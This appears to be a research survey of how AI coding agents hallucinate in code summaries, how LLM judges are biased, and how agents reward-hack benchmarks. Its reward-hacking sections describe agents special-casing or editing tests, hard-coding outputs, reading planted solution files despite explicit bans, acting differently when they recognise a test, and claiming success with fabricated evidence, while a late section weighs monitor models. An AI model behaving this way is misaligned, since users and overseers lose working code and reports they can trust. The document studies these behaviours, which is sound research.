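Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, asked Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4 to summarise 100 functions from popular Python and Java projects. Three people marked the errors in all 300 summaries. Of these errors, 35% were wrong descriptions of what the code does, often because the model had misread how the function depended on code elsewhere. Another 33% were claims that couldn't be confirmed from the code. Most of the rest were wrong data types (15%) or wrong names (14%). These percentages don't show how many summaries contained an error.

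*Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, hallucinates when summarising code. It hallucinated in 17% of its summaries of ordinary code. The rate rose to 97% when the researchers altered the code's meaning in ways designed to cause errors. A likely reason is that the model described what such code usually does instead of what the altered code did. The 97% rate doesn't apply to everyday work, but buggy code also does something other than what it seems to do, so summaries may be least reliable for the code that most needs explaining.

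Liu and colleagues studied three models that each wrote review comments on 264 code changes and commit messages for another 268. Two of the researchers sorted all 1,596 outputs by hand. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Verdict | Review comments | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 43–47% | 14–22% |
| Impossible to judge without knowing the project | 22–43% | 6–16% |
| Too generic to be useful | 2–20% | 7–16% |
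| Plausible and informative | 10–11% | 55–61% |

One commit message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, but the change applied only to versions below 3. One review comment recommended replacing `orderPathKey` with `orderPath`, although `orderPathKey` appeared nowhere in the change.

Hallucination here covers more than unfaithfulness. It also includes comments that contradict themselves and comments that describe the change without reviewing it. Comments that conflicted with the code made up 24% to 27% of the total. Liu and colleagues suggest that review comments did worse than commit messages because a reviewer has to find a problem that the change doesn't point out, while a commit message mostly describes what is there.

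All three models had at most eight billion parameters and were given only fragments of the surrounding code. Current agents can open the rest of the project, which should resolve many of the cases these models got wrong. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would see from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. However, larger models also have trouble with review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models systematically overcorrect, faulting code that meets its requirements.

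Researchers have long graded generated text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human-written version. This is a poor test of whether the text is faithful to the code, because "creates the file" and "never creates the file" share almost all their words. In Liu's study, the model with the best score on BLEU, the most common of these measures, also had the highest rate of hallucinated review comments. Bae and colleagues compared several such measures with human ratings of Python summaries and found correlations below 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

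### News summaries, extraction and labels

Outside software, people face the same problem with summaries of documents they haven't read. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases in tests by the European Broadcasting Union. That total also includes serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, so the share of answers with wrong facts was lower.

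Extraction is easier to check, at least in part. If a model pulls a date out of a contract, a simple search can confirm that the date appears there. But the search won't show whether it is the start date or the signing date, or whether the model missed a second date.

Developers can check a model's classifications against labels from people, but people also disagree with each other. A customer who writes "the app crashed and charged me twice" has reported both a fault and a billing problem. In bug triage, where someone decides how urgent each report is and who should handle it, two experienced developers may rank the same crash differently. When a model's label for such a message changes from one day to the next, either the model or the categories may be unreliable.

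When Liu and colleagues sorted their outputs, the two researchers doing the sorting disagreed about some of them. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the first trial round, kappa was 0.36 for review comments and 0.30 for commit messages. After the researchers revised their guidelines, it rose to 0.56 and 0.38, and it came close to 1 only after they discussed the remaining disagreements. A model tested against the first round's labels could have lost many points on cases where the researchers disagreed.

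### Common ground between text and code

Researchers in language processing described many of these errors before researchers in software engineering did. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) connects the two fields by reviewing 36 papers on code and 24 surveys of hallucination in language. It sorts errors in code into three groups. Factuality errors conflict with facts, for example by calling a library function that doesn't exist. Faithfulness errors depart from the request, as when a user asks for one sorting method and gets another. Compatibility errors occur when otherwise correct code fails because the computer has an older version of a library or lacks a folder.

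An invented package name is a factual error, whereas the summary of `load_settings` misrepresents the source it summarises. Compatibility has no close counterpart in prose, since a summary doesn't depend on the computer that displays it. Gao and colleagues relate the difference to the audience. People interpret text and may read past a false sentence, but a machine has to execute code and stops at a missing function.

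The review also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave wrong answers and then defended them with further false claims, a pattern researchers call snowballing. The models could later recognise many of these claims as mistakes. Similarly, the models that invented package names or copied vulnerabilities could often spot those errors when asked directly.

Gao and colleagues searched for papers in May 2025, so their review covers older models. It also does not settle how to distinguish a hallucination from an ordinary mistake. For instance, Al Hasan and Biswas treat the wrong use of a real function as misuse, while Gao and colleagues count it as a hallucination. Two papers can therefore report very different hallucination rates for similar code.

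### What a 59% hallucination rate means

Gao and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to the way people grade models. If a test awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, guessing can only raise the score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, subtracts points for wrong answers. When the penalty equals the reward, a guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

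The test also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate's denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, meaning it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Its wrong answers made up a much smaller share of all the questions.

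GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. The older Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 68% of the questions correctly, so 68% is a reasonable estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Out of 100 questions, it would then answer 68 correctly, about 19 wrongly, and the other 13 only partly or not at all. The wrong answers would make up 59% of the 32 it didn't get right.

The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it could also correctly answer ten of the questions it declined, it would still give 20 wrong answers, but its rate would be 20/30, or 67%.

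A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on an earlier version of the test was 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%.

The test's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is more useful for choosing a model. Before GPT-6.2 came out, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures imply that Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Claude got 68% right and 22% wrong. Someone who can easily check each answer might still prefer Claude.

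Models have improved a great deal on this test. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found only three models that gave more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that the models got worse, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

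AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, so it can't show how often the model would misdescribe a function placed in its context.

### Language models as judges

Because word counts don't reliably measure the quality of text and human readers are slow, developers often use a language model as a judge, either to score one answer or to choose the better of two. They also use these judges for code, particularly when there are no tests or when they care about something tests don't measure, such as readability.

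LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) scored how well judges predicted which code developers would prefer, with and without accounting for answer order. The two scores differed by 8% to 24% for leading general-purpose models and by 10% to 45% for models with extra training as judges. Models that score each answer separately avoid the problem, but they were less accurate overall.

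Length also sways judges. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a test for this that adds a long note defending one of the two programs but leaves the code unchanged, so a judge that changes its verdict is responding to the note.

The third well-known bias is a judge's preference for its own output. This is harder to establish because a strong model's answer may really be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that merely telling a judge which answers are its own can bias it in either direction.

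Even so, model judges often agree with people. The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, documented all three biases but found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Agreement is lower on text about code. At the software company Atlassian, *HalluJudge* (2026) used a model to check whether generated review comments matched the code, at an average cost of less than one cent. On average, 67% of the model's assessments agreed with developers' preferences about the same comments. That makes it useful for filtering out bad comments, but a team that relied on it alone would often go against its developers' preferences.

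In Bae's comparison, a plain LLM judge had a correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings of Python summaries, roughly ten times that of the word-counting measures. Bae's own method raised this to 0.46. It looks up the definitions a function depends on, then asks a model to check each sentence for the four common kinds of error. Without the definitions, the correlation fell back to 0.40, so much of the benefit came from showing the judge code it would otherwise have had to guess about. The comparison may overstate how well LLM judges perform, because three language models proposed the ratings and people then corrected them.

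A summary's overall score is the share of these checks it passes. A ten-sentence summary with one error fails one of its 40 checks and scores 0.975, even if the error is a claim that the program deletes nothing. The method also records which sentence failed, which someone about to run the program needs to know.

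## When do agents satisfy the tests but not the request?

Running a test suite is usually a more dependable way to grade a program than asking a model to judge a paragraph. But an agent can pass the tests without doing what the user asked. Suppose a user wants a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the project's only test checks that 100°C becomes 212°F. This function passes:

```python
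def to_fahrenheit(celsius):
    return 212
```

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. One method is special-casing, which means writing code for the tested inputs instead of the general problem. For example, a program might give the right answer for the temperatures in its tests and the wrong answer for every other temperature. An agent can also edit a test so that it accepts a wrong answer, or find the expected answers and copy them.

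Reward hacking doesn't require a language model or any intention to cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) recounts an early case involving GenProg, a system that evolved programs by changing them and keeping the ones that scored best. Its task was to sort a list, and it returned an empty one. This passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list always counts as ordered.

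### How training and use encourage it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on passing tests, the model gets the same reward for solving the problem as for writing code that handles only the tested cases. A shortcut that works can therefore become more common until somebody notices it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

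Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes this happening in a real training run. Some tasks required the model to operate a computer through its screen, and a small fraction of them opened on a login page without supplying a password. The model could earn the reward by guessing the password or getting around the page. Anthropic then built new tasks with the same obstacle. Every released Claude model it tested tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 also tried something more serious in about 20% of runs.

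Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. But since the older models guessed just as often, the test can't show how much those tasks contributed. An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic had checked these environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the shortcuts.

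A deployed model is no longer being trained, but tests often determine when its work is finished. An agent that must keep working until every test passes gets another chance to find a shortcut after each failure.

### Tests that contradict the request

It is often hard to tell from a passing result whether the agent solved the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

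The altered tests come in two versions. The one-off version changes a single expected value, so the temperature test, for example, would require 213 instead of 212. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 212 and 213 for the same input. The main prompt included instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so an agent could pass only by breaking these instructions.

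GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The scaffold may explain part of that difference, because the agents had tools only for the SWE-bench tasks, and Zhong and colleagues found that fuller scaffolds generally led to more cheating.

The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they often obeyed the ban on editing them and instead wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested.

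The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated on the contest problems. All four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to stop if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. On the conflicting contest problems, this prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. It helped much less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

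Gabor and colleagues object that many of these agents were correcting a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want. If a colleague had typed 213 by mistake, most people would be glad to have it fixed. That is a fair defence of the edits, but the agents had clear instructions to report the problem instead, and a user who gave those instructions would want to know that the tests had changed.

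Some cases are hard to classify even after reading the trajectory. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from relying on outdated names for its database settings, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. The model wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

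### Features that only work separately

SpecBench studies much larger programs, which developers are less likely to read in full. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to the core of an operating system. The reference solutions run from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real use would. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

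gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In one task, agents build a SQL database. The visible tests separately check `JOIN`, which links two tables, `GROUP BY`, which collects rows into groups, and `HAVING`, which filters the groups. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each command. One held-out query linked employees to their departments, grouped the result by a column from the linked tables, and filtered the groups. It failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns added by `JOIN`.

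Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that they paired with several other models. Visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. When Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6, its visible scores exceeded its held-out scores by an average of 43 to 48 points across three methods of choosing which attempts to develop further.

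The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But length is a rough guide, since the fitted trend explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide into independent parts.

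Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Stronger and weaker models scored about the same on the visible tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed the difference.

The most extreme case came from a task to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for the computer. Codex produced 2,900 lines that contained no working compiler. It had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table, and its program looked up the stored output whenever it received one of those tests. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

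Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the attempts selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

SpecBench treats every positive gap as reward hacking, but a program can also fail held-out tests because the agent lacked the skill to make the parts work together. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the SQL failure was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare. The gap also shrinks as models get better at programming, and there would be no obvious reason for that if it mainly measured a willingness to cheat.

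Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents neglected combinations of features only because no visible test covered them. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so passing three more would account for the whole improvement. The gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and several other gaps barely changed. For those tasks, the agents probably found the combinations hard to build, whether or not they could see the tests.

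A program can pass a higher share of SpecBench's visible tests than of its held-out ones even if it was developed without SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite as a guide. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite used during development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking, but that suite's weak coverage is a better explanation, because the model wasn't working from SpecBench's visible tests and so can't have gamed them.

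A small gap is reassuring only when the held-out score is high, because a program that fails every test in both suites also has a gap of zero.

Separating gaming from honest failure requires looking at how the code works. EvilGenie does this for 154 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Agents could read and edit some of the tests, while others were hidden from them. The table shows the results for the 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions.

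| Result | GPT-5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution solves only part of the problem. For example, it might calculate the answer for small inputs and return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not clear reward hacking. Whether it is acceptable depends largely on whether the agent tells the user about the limit. If heuristics counted as hacking, Claude Sonnet 4's rate would be about 23% instead of 2%.

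On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. GPT-5 special-cased the tests on four of them, Claude Sonnet 4 on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. Nine problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the contrast is consistent with the high rates on ImpossibleBench. Agents seem much more likely to special-case tests that they can't pass honestly.

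### Detecting a shortcut

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and an LLM judge that reads the solution. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Held-out tests also missed some flawed programs, including three heuristic solutions from Claude that passed every test.

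A check for changed files showed that Gemini had deleted the test script, usually after writing a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up its own temporary files. A user would still be annoyed to lose the script, but the deletion didn't improve the score.

The LLM judges did best. On the ordinary problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases across the whole benchmark, and they did not read every solution that all the detectors had cleared. Contest solutions are also short. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to detect cheating, they caught 86% to 89% of cases on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In the Django case, Claude Opus 4 accepted the backward compatibility argument.

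In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) avoided the need for a judge by planting a shortcut and recording whether agents used it. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Software in the container logged any access to those files. The researchers ran five agents with no warning and with four increasingly specific instructions. The table shows how often each agent accessed the planted files.

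| Model | No warning | Avoid any unintended shortcut | Avoid using leaked information | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

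The method shows fairly reliably whether an agent opened a file, but not always why. Roth and colleagues put a notice in the folder to discourage exploration, but it only describes the contents and doesn't forbid reading them. An agent looking around an unfamiliar project could reasonably open the folder. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 used the grading tests to match the expected behaviour, then told the user so and offered to redo the work without them. The first column therefore probably overstates how often agents deliberately cheated with the planted files. But the figures leave out any other shortcuts, so they are not a complete rate of reward hacking.

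The columns with explicit instructions are stronger evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accessed the files in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder and told it not to read the contents. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already run the files when it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but perhaps not running them. Gemini's higher rate after the general warning could be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs.

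Roth and colleagues also tested the other four models on two earlier benchmarks, with 100 samples each. The models hacked 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the planted files and the least on ImpossibleBench. A single "cheating rate" for a model would therefore mean little without a description of the shortcut and the alternatives.

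The effect of difficulty also depends on the test. Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, perhaps because a ready-made solution saves more work there. On ImpossibleBench, however, they cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut can require some understanding of the code, which takes longer to gain in a difficult project.

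### Reducing the rate

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the original tasks. It also prevented agents from editing the tests, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still read the tests and write code that special-cased them.

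Some models cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by asking for human help if they found an error in it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

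Asking an agent to review its own work is less reliable. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues asked models to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents could time each program separately, but the held-out test measured how fast a complete AI model trained with it. In 78.5% of cases, the program's measured speed improved but training got no faster, or the program failed in the held-out test. When the agents reviewed their history for signs of hacking after each improvement, the rate fell to 59.1%. On a set of optimisation problems, the same review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The rates for both tasks include improvements that were made without hacking but did not carry over to the held-out test, so they have the same weakness as SpecBench's gap.

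When users know which shortcut they want to rule out, it helps to name it. For four of the five agents tested with planted files, a ban on opening solutions or tests worked better than a general request to avoid shortcuts, and the fifth, Gemini, responded only to specific bans. Keeping a few realistic tests where the agent can't access them helps with shortcuts users haven't thought of, provided the tests combine features and don't just repeat the visible ones with different numbers.

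### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 show why it matters whether a report counts attempted or successful cheating. An automated classifier flagged training episodes in which the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large family of coding environments, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes contained cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. On environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

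The low success rate is encouraging for training, since cheating that earns no reward is less likely to be reinforced. It is less informative about how the model behaves when a shortcut is available. Anthropic also warns that attempt rates depend heavily on the environment, and that it's often debatable whether a particular action was wrong.

Hacking rates are much higher when the task can't be done honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, which fell to 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%.

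Early tests suggest that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less than other recent models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tentative results from an unfinished benchmark. Fable 5.2's average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating first looked like grading errors because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

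In one of the environments where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can recognise some benchmarks without being told, its measured cheating rate could be lower than its rate in ordinary work.

Anthropic has looked for this kind of recognition inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. But cheema points out that the system card gives little information on whether this made the model behave better or worse,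 or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct the measured cheating rates.

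## Where in a long task do agents go wrong?

An agent can fail even when it takes no shortcuts. The final test result doesn't show where it went wrong, and a failed run may contain dozens of commands, most of them sensible. Somebody has to read the trajectory to find the one that caused the failure.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs. These came from 1,794 complete trajectories of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three scaffolds on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. A language model drafted an analysis of each run, and two people then checked it against the trajectory and settled every label.

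### Three points in a failed run

The researchers labelled up to three steps in each failed run, where a step is one turn in which the model reasons and takes one action. The decisive error is the step that, in hindsight, determined the failure, which isn't always the agent's first mistake. Lock-in is the step after which the run never recovered. The first visible sign is the earliest output that shows something is wrong, such as an error message. Some runs never showed a visible sign.

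The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, which means many agents took most of their steps after the decisive error.

These figures seem to leave five steps for correcting the error, but the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. The median gap can differ from the difference between the two medians. Suppose three runs have decisive errors at steps 1, 7 and 12, and lock in at steps 2, 20 and 12. The medians, 7 and 12, are five steps apart, but the gaps are 1, 13 and 0 steps, so the median gap is 1. In the study, 39% of decisive errors left no steps for recovery, while about 20% left more than ten.

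In one run, an error GPT-5 made at step 2 stayed hidden until step 23. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a project folder whose changes the program Git records. It ran a command to find the repository and move into it, but the command left it outside the repository, in a folder called `/app`. The command printed nothing, as it would have if the move had succeeded, so the output didn't reveal the failure. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6. The agent then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to record the files with Git and got an error that the folder was not a repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

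### What causes the decisive error?

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, which they call an epistemic error. In 32.8% the agent lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4% the trigger was outside its control.

| Group | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
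| Epistemic | False premise: acts on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Neglects a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Misreads a command's output | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence | Lacks knowledge of the field, tool or API | 24.0% |
| Competence | Chooses a sound plan but carries it out badly | 8.8% |
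| Environment | Meets an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | 0.6% |

The most common trigger is a false premise, which can start with an ordinary error message. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rights. It began its first command with `sudo`, which runs a command as the administrator, and got the reply `sudo: not found`. This error means only that the `sudo` program isn't installed, but the agent wrote that it lacked administrator rights.

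The agent was apparently already running as the administrator. Its next command was meant to create the folder and, only if that succeeded, run a second part. The second part ran and produced the same message about `sudo`, so the folder now existed. But the agent reported that it couldn't create the folder. It built a substitute under its own home directory, set the access rights there and carefully checked them.

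*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a failure caused by a gap in knowledge. An agent had to make Django pass security settings to `psql`, the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database. The agent's code passed them as command-line arguments, but `psql` reads them from environment variables, and nothing in Django's code showed this. A failure can also come from the environment, such as when a download server doesn't respond.

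The epistemic group was the largest for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. Its share of failures ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. The exact split depends on judgement, and someone could reasonably classify the `sudo` case as a lack of knowledge about how the shell works.

### What happens after an error

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. But only about 27% of all runs with an error succeeded, since about 433 of the 610 successful runs contained one and another 1,184 runs failed.

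Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar rate. Across 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The two studies may share some data, since both drew on published trajectories.

Agents' chances of recovering from a first mistake varied greatly with the kind of task. Those fixing bugs on SWE-bench still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those on Terminal-Bench. Yet the bug-fixing agents were worse at noticing mistakes, and in 76% of cases they showed no sign in their reasoning of having noticed. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to feedback from tests, which can reveal an error the agent has missed and confirm that it has been fixed.

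In Zhao's study, successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The last two percentages presumably count only runs that received a signal. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a successful run has no lock-in and its agent can respond at any time, while half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12.

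Most agents kept working after lock-in. The table shows the main activity in the rest of each failed run.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
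| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including some where it wasn't the main activity. Rahman and colleagues describe agents behaving similarly by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They saw this most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose it.

In 84% of the runs with fabrication, it began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate results because they have failed, rather than failing because they fabricate. That is plausible, but the way lock-in is defined biases the data towards this conclusion. An agent that fakes a result has usually stopped working on the real one, so an annotator would tend to place lock-in at or before that step.

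### Could a second model give early warning?

If the decisive error comes early, a second model monitoring the run might catch it in time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asking whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 of these excerpts from 600 runs, half of which had failed.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

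Some failures were easy to see in the output. Given only the task's name, the monitor caught 38% of environment problems. It caught just 3% of neglected requirements, because it hadn't been given the requirements. With them, it caught 22%, and the share of false premises it caught rose from 15% to 32%. It probably missed many of the rest because it reads the same misleading output as the agent. In the website run, the silence after step 2 would have looked like success to either.

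The wording of the question also made early warnings unlikely. The monitor was asked whether lock-in had passed, so flagging a run before lock-in was, strictly speaking, a wrong answer. Asking it to look for unchecked assumptions might work better, but the study didn't test that.

A second model helped more when it could intervene. Liu and colleagues took 108 bug reports that the OpenHands agent had failed to resolve with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added a reviewer based on the same model. The agent had to consult the reviewer before exploring the code and before writing a fix, and the reviewer periodically read the history to look for common failures. Together they resolved 24 of the 108, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4, working alone in OpenHands, resolved seven. The study gives no figure for rerunning the original agent, which would probably have resolved a few by chance.

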